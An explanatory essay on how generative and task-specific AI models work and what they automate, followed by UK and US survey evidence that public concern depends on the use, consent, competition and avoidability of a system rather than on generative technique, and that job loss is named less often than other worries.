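# Public concern about generative AI and task-specific machine learning, and the part played by job loss

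## What generative and task-specific models are, and what it means to automate a job

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video resembling the material it was trained on. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and programs that turn a typed description into a picture. Task-specific (or narrow) machine learning does one defined task, such as scoring a mammogram for signs of cancer or identifying the bird in a recording. Both are called "AI", and both are forms of machine learning, in which developers build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

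A common claim is that people who object to AI mean chatbots and image generators, and that they object mainly because these programs take work away from people. Either part of this claim could be wrong. Testing it requires some understanding of how generative and task-specific models work, and of what it means to say that a machine has automated a job.

### How a bird-call recogniser works

Bioacoustics is the study of animals through the sounds they make. One of its tasks, identifying which species called in days of forest recordings, is about as plain as machine learning tasks get. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser from Google's research laboratories that works on five-second clips.

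Each clip is a list of 160,000 numbers that give the height of the sound wave 32,000 times per second. The program converts them into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and pitch on the other, so a steady whistle appears as a line. The spectrogram then goes into a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that multiplies numbers by weights, or parameters, whose values are set during training. The main network in Perch has 12 million weights. It reduces the spectrogram to 1,536 numbers, and a final layer uses those to compute a score for each of 14,795 labels, which cover 14,597 species and 198 other kinds of sound.

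The scores become probabilities through a formula, the softmax, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Take an invented case with only three species, in which a clip scores 2 for Carolina wren, 1 for American redstart and 0 for white-throated sparrow. The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In notation, the recogniser estimates

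p(label | input),

the probability of a label given the input.

Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, called the loss. Suppose an expert has listened to the clip and written down "Carolina wren". The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the expert's answer, which here is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If the expert had written "American redstart", the loss would have been −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. Gradient descent then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *Behind the Scenes of Sound ID in Merlin*, Hoffman and Van Horn describe the same repeated cycle of predicting, comparing with the experts' answers, and adjusting for Merlin, a bird-identification app.

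What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the labels. Merlin's experts marked exactly when each bird called. Hoffman and Van Horn explain that they did this because, if the label covers a whole 30-second recording of a nuthatch and another bird sings in the background, training pushes the network towards calling both birds nuthatches.

### How a language model works

A generative model is built from a collection of examples, with the aim of producing new examples that appear to come from the same source (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell explains in *Generative AI for Health* (2026) that a classifier estimates p(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given data X, whereas a generative model estimates p(X), the distribution of the data, and then draws new samples from it.

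For text, that sounds hopeless at first. Nobody can tabulate the probability of every possible paragraph, and the 2025 draft of a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), points out that even the whole web is too small to yield good counts for entire sentences, because people keep inventing new ones. The way round the problem is to build the text one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of *n* tokens, the rules of probability give

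p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of generative model behind chatbots, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to estimate these probabilities.

The newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To choose, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.44 selects "all", anything from there up to 0.77 selects "the", and so on. If the draw selects "all", the program adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The probability of continuing with "all the"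 is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and that of "all your" is 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.07. A chatbot writes its whole reply by repeating these steps.

At each step, a language model works much like the bird recogniser. It scores a fixed list of options, and its training uses the same cross-entropy loss and gradient descent. If the next word in the training text was "your", the loss is −ln 0.15, or 1.90. The bird recogniser needs somebody to say which species called, but the right answer for a language model is already in the text, as the next word. Because no expert has to label anything, almost everything people have written and put online can serve as training data.

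This kind of training produces a program that continues text. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on instructions paired with responses, and then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one.

Most image generators rely on diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures until only noise remains, and a network learns to remove it a little at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. *Image Generation Models* (2026) compares adding the noise to dissolving a sugar cube in a cup of tea.

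### What the difference means in practice

The bird recogniser can only answer with something on its list. A language model also picks from a list at each step, but the number of possible replies multiplies with every pick. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, but even a nine-token reply, with just three plausible tokens at each step, could come out in 19,683 ways, which is more than the number of labels in Perch.

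This affects how people can check the results. *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) reports a test in which researchers played calls from 20 species to a recorder at seven distances and ran the recordings through BirdNET, another widely used recogniser. BirdNET named 19 or 20 of the species correctly at distances up to 24 feet. At 48 feet it named 16, or 18 when it also had information about the location. The test is small, but each answer is either right or wrong, so anyone can score it. A letter of condolence or a cover illustration can't be scored this way, and Mitchell accordingly lists generative systems as harder to evaluate. But whether an output can be marked depends at least as much on the question as on the model. A chatbot's answer to a sum is as easy to mark as a bird's name, and Jurafsky and Martin describe a stage of training built on problems with a clear right answer.

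The amounts of training data differ greatly. Perch's developers used about 1.54 million labelled recordings, mostly from Xeno-Canto and iNaturalist, two public collections to which volunteers contribute. Merlin's first release drew on 140 hours of audio with birds in it and 126 hours of other noises, such as passing cars. Even that much is hard to collect. According to its project page, the Merlin project seeks more than 100 recordings per species, and only a fifth of the world's bird species have enough. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two recent language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Recordings and tokens are not comparable units, but the sizes of the networks give a rough idea of the gap. The DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion parameters, over 100,000 times as many as the main network in Perch.

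The training data also come from different sources. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose theirs. For open models, according to Jurafsky and Martin, the main source is Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web produced by a non-profit organisation, and much of that text is under copyright. Someone who wrote a web page may have had no idea that anyone would train a model on it, whereas a birder who uploads a recording to Merlin's archive at least knows that the archive exists.

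Generative and task-specific models often differ in who uses them directly. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but a program that reads mammograms gives its results to a radiologist, and the patient may never hear of it. Some task-specific systems are also used directly by the public. BirdNET has more than two million active users, according to the University of Würzburg's *Identify birds offline* (2026), and its newest app recognises 8,927 bird species on a phone without an internet connection. People who identify a bird this way are using machine learning as directly as people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, though they may not think of it as "AI".

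### How "AI" came to mean chatbots

That last possibility has to do with a change in what people mean by "artificial intelligence". For most of its history, the term covered a wide field in which text generators were a small part. Jurafsky and Martin recall that until about 2019 the normal way to solve a language problem was to label some data and train a classifier for that problem. Prompting, in which a user types a request to a general model, replaced this, and in late 2022 OpenAI released a prompted model to the public as ChatGPT. MIT Sloan's *Machine learning and generative AI* recounts that many organisations then turned their attention from older kinds of machine learning to generative AI, which is itself a branch of machine learning.

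In everyday speech, too, "AI" seems to have come to mean generative AI. Michael Biehl, a professor of machine learning at the University of Groningen, complains about this in an interview, *The GenAI-bubble will burst, but don't give up on AI altogether* (Vlek, 2025). He is a critic of generative AI and gives only his impression. Mitchell has noticed the opposite mistake in medical writing, where authors use "GenAI" to mean all of AI. If specialists use the terms this loosely, some respondents to a survey on how people feel about "AI" may well give their opinions of ChatGPT, and others their opinions of something else.

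"Generative AI" usually refers to a product, which may contain several models of different types. Some systems do not fit neatly into either class.

### Tasks, jobs and automation

A job is a bundle of tasks, each a single activity. Machines generally take over tasks, which does not necessarily mean they take over the whole job.

Imagine an illustrator who draws book covers for a small publisher, 40 hours a week. The figures are invented.

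| Task | Hours a week | Could AI do it or speed it up? | What happens at this publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the brief with the editor | 4 | No | No change |
| Draw rough sketches | 8 | Yes | An image generator makes them |
| Draw the finished cover | 20 | Yes | The illustrator uses a tool that fills in backgrounds, and needs 10 hours |
| Prepare files for the printer | 5 | Yes | No change |
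| Write invoices and emails | 3 | Yes | No change |

Exposure is an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. This job has an exposure of four tasks in five, which a headline might report as "80 per cent of illustration at risk", yet the publisher uses AI in only two of them. Exposure does not measure what an employer will pay for, what readers will accept, or what happens to the illustrator.

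Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do, as with the rough sketches. Augmentation means a person still does the task, but faster or better with a machine's help, as with the finished cover. The two can be hard to tell apart. If drawing backgrounds counts as a separate task, for example, then the publisher automated that too.

Most people who worry about AI and jobs are worried about displacement, which happens when workers lose employment, commissions or pay because machines have taken over tasks. In the example, automation has freed eight hours a week. Cutting the illustrator's contract from 40 hours to 32 would be displacement, but there is none if the illustrator spends the eight hours on more covers at the same pay. The publisher has a similar choice about the ten hours saved on the finished cover, which is why a tool that only "helps" can still make an illustrator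 nervous.

All of these terms apply equally to task-specific models. A recogniser that processes a month of forest recordings automates listening that an ornithologist would otherwise have to do, or that nobody would have had time to do.

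## Systems that do not fit the division

Several scientific programs use the same methods as chatbots and image generators, yet few people seem to object to them. Other programs do a single task, as a bird recogniser does, but people earn a living from that task. Both kinds are hard to reconcile with the idea that public concern depends on whether a model is generative or task-specific.

### Generative models in the sciences

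AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, was not generative. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe how they replaced AlphaFold 2's final stage with diffusion. In training, the program shifts the atoms of a known molecule by random amounts, and the network learns to work out where they belong. It learns local chemistry, such as how neighbouring atoms bond, from small shifts and the overall shape from large ones. To predict a new structure, the program starts from random positions, as an image generator starts from pure noise. For most of their tests, the researchers generated 25 predictions and kept the one with the highest confidence score.

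Because it uses diffusion, the new model tended to generate plausible shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues call this hallucination, a fault also found in chatbots. They greatly reduced it by adding predictions from an older version of AlphaFold to the training data, because that version shows such stretches as long, loose loops.

AlphaFold 3 has the same general purpose and main source of data as AlphaFold 2 but uses a generative technique, so comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment. If people objected to the technique itself, AlphaFold 3 should have drawn complaints that AlphaFold 2 did not. There is little sign of that, although most people have presumably never heard of the change.

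Both versions learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists determined by experiment. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* counts at least 60,000 contributing biologists and says anyone can use the data without restriction. Repeating their experiments would cost about $19 billion, according to *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, which also credits the archive with making AlphaFold possible. So AlphaFold depends on other people's professional work, and companies have built on that work. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced a proprietary drug design engine that more than doubles that model's accuracy on the test cases least like the training examples. The company raised $5 billion in November, when its first medicines had not yet reached clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

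GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, also uses diffusion, and Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, place it in the family of methods behind "generative AI". Let X₀ be the state of the world's weather now, X₋₁ its state 12 hours ago, and X₁ to X₃₀ its states at 12-hour steps over the next 15 days. GenCast estimates

p(X₁, …, X₃₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₃₀ | X₂₉, X₂₈).

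This is the language model's formula with weather in place of words, except that each step looks back at only the last two states.

A model that draws samples is useful to forecasters because it can show separate possible outcomes rather than their average. Suppose a typhoon is equally likely to pass 200 kilometres north or 200 kilometres south of a city. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the average of the two, a blurred storm that matches neither outcome. GenCast produces one definite forecast each time it is run with fresh noise, so roughly half of its forecasts should go north and half south. Researchers later used GenCast to forecast Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in 2019. Its predicted tracks covered a wide area seven days before landfall and drew together as landfall approached. Price and colleagues also compared sets of 50 GenCast forecasts with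 those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based system was the best in operation. GenCast did significantly better on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 measures.

Its successor, FGN, does without diffusion. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, feed the network 32 random numbers that adjust its behaviour everywhere at once, so that each draw gives a different forecast in a single pass. In training, the model makes two forecasts of each quantity, x₁ and x₂, and the loss is

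½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|,

where y is what the weather actually did. The loss rises as the forecasts move away from the truth and falls as they move apart from each other. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, forecasts of 18 and 22 have a loss of 0, whereas two forecasts of 18 have a loss of 2. The model therefore learns to spread its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. FGN is more accurate than GenCast and eight times faster. It still draws samples, so it is still generative, but a definition of generative AI that mentioned diffusion would miss it.

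In drug design, the output is a new molecule. Rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was developed. A program called PandaOmics ranked the proteins a drug might act on, using data from patients' tissue as well as publications, clinical trials and grant applications. It ranked first an enzyme called TNIK, which researchers had not studied as a target for this disease. Another program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme. Chemists chose which ones to make, partly by how easy they would be to synthesise. The early compounds blocked TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team improved them until it had rentosertib. The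 process took about 18 months, compared with the three to five years that *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives as usual.

*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose of rentosertib could on average breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres. It adds that the drug's benefit still needs confirming. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in a Phase III trial, a large trial that usually comes before approval. The company's headline called rentosertib a "Generative AI-Driven Innovative Drug". Evidently it expects that description to attract investors and doctors, although a novelist might well avoid advertising a book that way.

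Of these systems, NatureLM-audio is the most like a chatbot. Robinson, Miron and colleagues (*NatureLM-audio*, 2024) built it around Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta. A separate network converts a recording into a form that Llama can process, and Llama writes its answer token by token. Because Llama might write a name that matches no listed species, the researchers match its answer to the species with the most similar spelling. In a test with 264 bird species, NatureLM-audio was right 77.8 per cent of the time, against 74.4 per cent for an earlier version of Perch. In another test, with 200 species it had not been trained on, it named 34.3 per cent of recordings correctly, compared with the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing.

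Like Perch, NatureLM-audio learned largely from Xeno-Canto and iNaturalist. Two programs can thus learn from the same volunteers' recordings and give the same answer, "Carolina wren", although only one of them is generative. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version, which scored 80.8 per cent on the 264 birds but fell from 82 to 36 per cent on a test of everyday sounds. They also released a training collection of 44 million pairs of audio and text. A language model wrote some of the text, and programs assembled some of the audio.

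Mitchell addresses this by classifying the task separately from the technique. A predictive task is to find out something about a thing that already exists, and a generative task is to make something new. On this view, AlphaFold 3 and NatureLM-audio use generative techniques for predictive tasks, which may be why people don't think of them as "generative AI". The approach works less well for rentosertib, because it is a new molecule.

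### Narrow programs that compete with people

Machine translation has one purpose, and people were using it long before ChatGPT. But a modern translation program is technically a language model that estimates the probability of a translation given the original text, one token at a time. It learns from texts that human translators have already translated. It also produces what translators sell, and some of them blame it for falling pay.

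Synthetic narration is just as narrow. The program turns written text into speech, as for an audiobook, but it can't answer a question or plot a story. It learns from recordings of people reading aloud, such as LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings made for this purpose. Robinson and colleagues also used LibriTTS, mixing up to four human speakers together so that NatureLM-audio could practise counting voices. After training that included speech and music, the model was right 67.7 per cent of the time about whether one or several zebra finches were calling. Without the speech and music, it was right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance.

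A program that counts finches is no threat to professional audiobook narrators. But the recordings used to build it could also be used, with the same permissions, to build a program that narrates novels, and narrators would have good reason to mind that. Since the data are identical, any difference in how narrators feel about the two programs must come from what each program is for.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is harder to place because it uses general language models for a narrow purpose, diagnosing medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study, published in *Science* that month, that tested MAI-DxO and generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials.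 On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47. Diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks, and simulated patients don't need to be examined or reassured, but these are large margins on a task that doctors train for years to do.

A system like this has most of the features that anger illustrators. It relies on models trained on vast amounts of other people's writing, and it does skilled work that somebody is now paid to do. Yet *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in medicine from the two years after ChatGPT's release, found that the tone was generally positive and became more so. The items rarely explained that these models generate their answers, so the technique probably isn't what most people are reacting to. The study covers what people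 publish, however, which may differ from what patients think.

### Five properties in one label

The everyday distinction combines at least five questions: whether the system uses a generative technique, whether it learned from people's creative or professional work, whether those people agreed, whether its output competes with them, and whether people who don't want the system can avoid it.

The table gives rough answers for ten systems, chosen to favour awkward cases. The last column is a judgement about the usual reaction, not a survey result.

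| System | Generative technique? | Learned from people's work? | Did they agree? | Competes with them? | Avoidable? | Usual reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perch | No | Yes, volunteers' recordings | Mostly | Hardly | Yes | Accepted |
| GenCast | Yes | Yes, weather agencies' records | Yes | With an agency's own forecasts | No | Accepted |
| AlphaFold 3 | Yes | Yes, laboratory results | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Accepted |
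| NatureLM-audio | Yes | Yes, recordings and the text behind Llama | Recordists mostly, writers mostly not | Hardly | Yes | Accepted |
| Rentosertib's design programs | Yes, in part | Yes, published research | Unclear | Partly, with chemists | Yes | Accepted |
| MAI-DxO | Yes | Yes, the text behind its language models | Mostly not | With doctors, if clinics adopt it | Depends on the clinic | Mixed |
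| Machine translation | Yes | Yes, human translations | Mostly not | Yes | Mostly | Mixed |
| Synthetic narration | Yes | Yes, recorded voices | Varies | Yes | If the seller labels it | Resented |
| Image generator | Yes | Yes, pictures from the web | Mostly not | Yes | Less and less | Resented |
| Fraud scoring of benefit claims | No | No, claimants' records | No | No | No | Resented |

Knowing whether a system is generative is almost no help in predicting whether people accept or resent it. Four of the five accepted systems are generative, and so are two of the three resented ones. Knowing whether a system learned from people's work doesn't help much either, because nearly all of them did.

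Consent and competition account for these systems better, though competition needs a closer definition. GenCast learned from the European Centre's record of past weather and then beat the centre's own forecasts, which resembles what image generators do to illustrators. However, the centre is a public body that exists to improve forecasts, and GenCast still needs an agency's analysis of today's weather to start from. Structural biologists are in a similar position, since Abramson and colleagues expect new experiments to supply the training data for better models. Competition seems to matter when a system's output takes income away from particular people.

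Consent is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Scientific journals generally require authors to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, so biologists who want to publish have little choice. Those who deposited a structure in 1995 could hardly have foreseen AlphaFold, but unlike most illustrators who put a portfolio online, they knew that strangers would use their data freely.

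The table can't show whether lack of consent or competition matters more, because consent is usually missing where competition is strongest. Synthetic narration could help to separate the two. Suppose a company builds a program from one narrator's voice, with fair payment and the narrator's full agreement. Other narrators may still lose bookings to the program. If they object, as seems likely, their complaint is about competition alone, and even successful lawsuits over training data would not help them.

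Machine translation fits the division worst. Developers mostly used translators' work without asking them, and the output competes with them directly, yet the public has used it for years without much protest. This may be because it mostly translates things nobody would have paid to have translated, such as a menu or a message from a cousin abroad. Another reason may be that readers seldom know who translated a book but can easily picture an illustrator. If so, public resentment depends partly on how visible the affected workers are, and is a poor measure of how much they lose.

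People resent fraud scoring because claimants can't refuse it and a wrong score can leave them unable to pay their rent, not because it copies art or takes claimants' jobs. An unavoidable system becomes a grievance when it is used to decide something about the people who can't avoid it. Almost everybody depends on weather forecasts, but forecasts aren't used that way.

The five properties do not cover every concern. Zhou and colleagues cite research on reactions to AI-generated art on TikTok. Some people objected that it unfairly copied human artists, but others simply found the pictures unsettling, a reaction that no licensing agreement would change.

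### When the label is good enough

"Generative AI" is still a useful phrase. Most everyday categories have blurred edges, and people manage to use them. If a magazine tells its contributors that it doesn't want generative AI, they understand that the rule doesn't cover the weather forecast on the back page. The image generators that most people have come across fall on the same side of the division by all five properties, and a short name for such systems is worth having even if it misclassifies systems that predict protein shapes.

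If a university banned "generative AI" from research and defined it by technique, enforcing the ban as written would restrict researchers' tools without protecting artists or anyone else. Its biologists could use AlphaFold 2 but not AlphaFold 3, and its ornithologists could identify a wren with Perch but not with NatureLM-audio. If the definition mentioned diffusion, its meteorologists would lose GenCast but keep FGN, which does the same job better.

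Defining generative AI by its output causes different problems. A ban on systems that produce text, images or sound would not cover AlphaFold 3, which produces the coordinates of atoms, but it would cover the translation program that a hospital uses when a patient and a nurse share no language. Products that contain several models are also hard to classify. If a product scores scans with a classifier and uses a language model to write up the result, it is unclear whether the ban would cover the scoring.

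A law can also be too narrow. If legislators assumed that public anger about "AI" was about generative AI and regulated only that, the law would not cover fraud scoring, which people cannot opt out of.

Rules that name the actual objection avoid most of these problems. A publisher that wants to protect illustrators can refuse machine-made covers. A hospital that worries about privacy can restrict which outside services receive patients' records, whatever type of model those services run. Such rules take more work to write, because somebody first has to find out what people object to.

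## Which uses of AI worry people in surveys

Many opinion polls cover "AI" in general, so it is hard to know which uses respondents had in mind. A few pollsters have asked about specific uses, and their results don't support the idea that people worry about generative AI but accept other kinds.

### Six uses compared

The most useful survey is *How do people feel about AI?* The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, ran it with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. The 3,513 respondents came from a randomly selected panel of UK adults. They first read a definition of AI that mentioned analysing data, acting without human direction, and generating text, images, music or videos. They then rated how beneficial each of eight uses would be and, separately, how much it concerned them, so they could call the same use both beneficial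 and concerning.

The report's text gives the level of concern for six of the eight uses. In the table, "beneficial" and "concerned" each combine the answers "very" and "fairly". The last column shows the share of people who picked job cuts from a list of possible concerns about that use.

| Use | Type | Beneficial (%) | Concerned (%) | Picked job cuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Task-specific | 45 | 75 | 54 |
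| Mental health chatbots | Generative | 36 | 63 | 41 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | Task-specific | 47 | 59 | 45 |
| Robotic care assistants | Task-specific | 55 | 58 | 53 |
| General-purpose LLMs, such as ChatGPT | Generative | 63 | 47 | 42 |
| Facial recognition in policing | Task-specific | 91 | 39 | 42 |

Concern averages 55 per cent for the two generative uses and 58 per cent for the four task-specific ones. It varies more within each group, by 16 percentage points between the two generative uses and by 36 between the highest and lowest task-specific uses. Whether generative AI appears to be the bigger worry therefore depends on which uses are compared. Concern about mental health chatbots, a generative use, is 24 points higher than concern about facial recognition, but concern about LLMs is 28 points lower than concern about driverless cars.

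The remaining two uses, assessing cancer risk from a scan and assessing whether someone will repay a loan, are both task-specific. On balance, people saw more benefit than concern in each, so including them would probably lower the task-specific average. If only a quarter of respondents were concerned about each, that average would be 47 per cent, eight points below the generative average. Generative uses may therefore worry people somewhat more, as is commonly claimed, but the gap would be only half the difference in concern between a chatbot for general use and a chatbot for mental health.

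The researchers also calculated a "net benefit" for each use by subtracting each person's concern score from their benefit score. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), who analysed the same data in *Artificial intelligence*, give the range as −3 to +3. LLMs such as ChatGPT averaged 0.38, so by this measure the public is mildly in favour of them. They scored well below cancer scans (1.34) and facial recognition (1.17), but above robotic care assistants (−0.07) and mental health chatbots (−0.56). Driverless cars had the worst ratings.

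Concern differs widely between groups, and the differences depend on the use. Facial recognition concerned 57 per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents, against 39 per cent of the public. Welfare assessment concerned 71 per cent of Black respondents, against 59 per cent overall. There were only 198 Black respondents, so these figures are rough, but the gaps are wide. Sippy and colleagues also found a political divide over welfare assessment, which had a net benefit of −0.6 among people with left-wing views and 0.2 among those with right-wing views. For LLMs, the two groups were almost level, at 0.3 and 0.4. People seem to worry most about systems that judge people when they expect to be judged unfavourably themselves, or sympathise with those who do. LLMs don't divide people in this way, and people on low incomes were slightly less concerned about them than average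 (42 per cent against 47).

Most people had no experience of the AI uses they were rating. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI for assessing welfare claims, compared with 61 per cent for LLMs and 93 per cent for driverless cars. Concern about welfare assessment is therefore mostly a reaction to a one-line description, and it could change considerably if people learned how such systems work or had direct experience of one.

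### What Americans would let AI do

In the United States, the best evidence on separate uses comes from the Pew Research Center. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, which asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. The share who wanted at least a small role was 74 per cent for forecasting the weather, 70 per cent for finding financial crimes, 66 per cent for developing new medicines, 61 per cent for identifying suspects and 46 per cent for mental health support. Majorities wanted AI to play no role in governing the country (60 per cent), judging whether two people could fall in love (66 per cent) or advising people about their faith in God (73 per cent).

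This ranking doesn't depend on the technique used either. GenCast and the programs that designed rentosertib are generative, yet they do the two scientific jobs on the list that Americans readily hand over to AI. Respondents were presumably not thinking about how the software works. Matchmaking needs only a program that scores pairs of people, but two-thirds reject AI for it. The unpopular uses are all personal or involve authority over other people.

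In Pew's survey, 70 per cent of Americans wanted AI to play some role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, so the previous section's table needs correcting where it gives "resented" as the usual reaction to fraud scoring of such claims. Claimants and their allies evidently resent it more than the general public does. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the British concern about welfare assessment, because catching cheats sounds better than deciding who gets help, and people can accept a small role for a system that still worries them.

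The figure that best supports the common claim comes from the same survey, in which 53 per cent said the increased use of AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and 16 per cent said it would improve it. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50 and 5 per cent. People are unlikely to expect better weather forecasts to make them less creative, so many of these respondents were probably thinking of chatbots and image generators, although the question said only "artificial intelligence". Another 76 per cent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, a worry that only generative AI raises. These questions are about AI's effects on people and information, while the list of ten areas is about which tasks people would give to AI. The 53 per cent and the 74 per cent therefore don't measure the same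 thing, and many people must have given both answers.

In the third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey, people chose between pairs of possible AI applications, each with stated risks and benefits. The application generally influenced their choices more than the risks or benefits did. They liked AI that detects cancer or finds people who need financial support, and disliked AI that marks homework or predicts whether someone will fail to repay a loan. Finding people in financial need and predicting who will default are nearly the same statistical problem, and the same model could do both with different labels, but the first is used to offer help and the second to refuse loans.

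### Diagnosis and care

The everyday distinction between generative AI and task-specific machine learning looks most convincing in medicine. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 86 per cent of people thought AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan was beneficial, but only 36 per cent thought mental health chatbots were. Both uses are medical, so a general liking for health technology can't explain the difference.

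They also differ in whether they replace human contact. A scan reader works out of the patient's sight, and a doctor still explains the result, whereas a mental health chatbot replaces a conversation with another person. Robotic care assistants help to separate these explanations, because they do physical work such as lifting patients out of bed and don't need to generate text or pictures. They concerned 58 per cent of respondents, nearly as many as mental health chatbots did. Loss of human contact was the most common specific worry about both, chosen by 82 per cent for the robots and 68 per cent for the chatbots. So people seem to object to machines as carers, whether or not the machines are generative. The natural way to test this further would be to ask about a system like MAI-DxO, which is generative but diagnoses, and neither the British nor the American survey did so.

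People approve of using AI to scan for cancer, but with reservations. In the same survey, 64 per cent worried that doctors would rely too heavily on AI instead of their own judgement, and 50 per cent that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. Only 46 per cent expected it to be more accurate than a doctor. The main appeal was earlier detection, which 85 per cent picked as a benefit.

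People may also use AI in ways they don't approve of. In a March 2026 survey of 2,093 UK adults, reported in King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, 15 per cent had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another National Health Service provider, and one in ten had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. Among those who sought health advice this way, the most common reasons were convenience and curiosity, and 39 per cent had been unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a GP. Some people who use a chatbot for mental health support may well think it is a poor substitute for a therapist, but use it because they can't get an appointment.

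### How often people mention jobs

When pollsters ask about jobs directly, most people expect losses. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expect more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 American adults, half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The fear was more common among Democrats (61 per cent) than Republicans (47 per cent).

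When people explain their worries in their own words, they mention jobs much less. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57 per cent of adults rated the risks of AI to society as high. Kennedy and colleagues asked them for the main reason and sorted the replies into categories, which could overlap. The most common was the loss of human abilities and connections, such as people becoming lazy or unable to think critically (27 per cent), followed by the accuracy of information (18 per cent), losing control of AI (17 per cent) and misuse such as crime (11 per cent). New Space Economy (2025), a news site that summarised the survey, gives the share naming job loss as 9 per cent. Roughly 15 per cent of all adults therefore rate the risks as high and mention lost abilities or connections, while roughly 5 per cent rate them as high and mention jobs. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that among people who rated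 AI's benefits as high, 1 per cent gave filling labour shortages or creating jobs as the reason.

Part of the gap between 71 per cent and 9 per cent comes from the form of the questions. People answering the jobs question make a prediction, and they can predict job losses without thinking them the worst thing about AI. In response to an open question, they give one main reason, usually whatever comes to mind first. But job loss doesn't come top even when people are prompted with it. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 4,446 adults rated several possible worries. More than 70 per cent were concerned about job loss, but something else on the list worried people more.

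In the British figures in the table, people picked job cuts as a concern less often for LLMs than for other systems, which counts against the idea that fear for jobs sets generative AI apart. They picked job cuts most often for driverless cars and robotic care assistants, where it is easy to picture the taxi driver or carer who loses work. For LLMs, job cuts came sixth among the eight specific concerns on offer, at 42 per cent. Damage to people's own problem-solving and critical thinking came first by a wide margin (66 per cent), followed by bias, harmful content, unclear responsibility for mistakes, and copyright (45 per cent).

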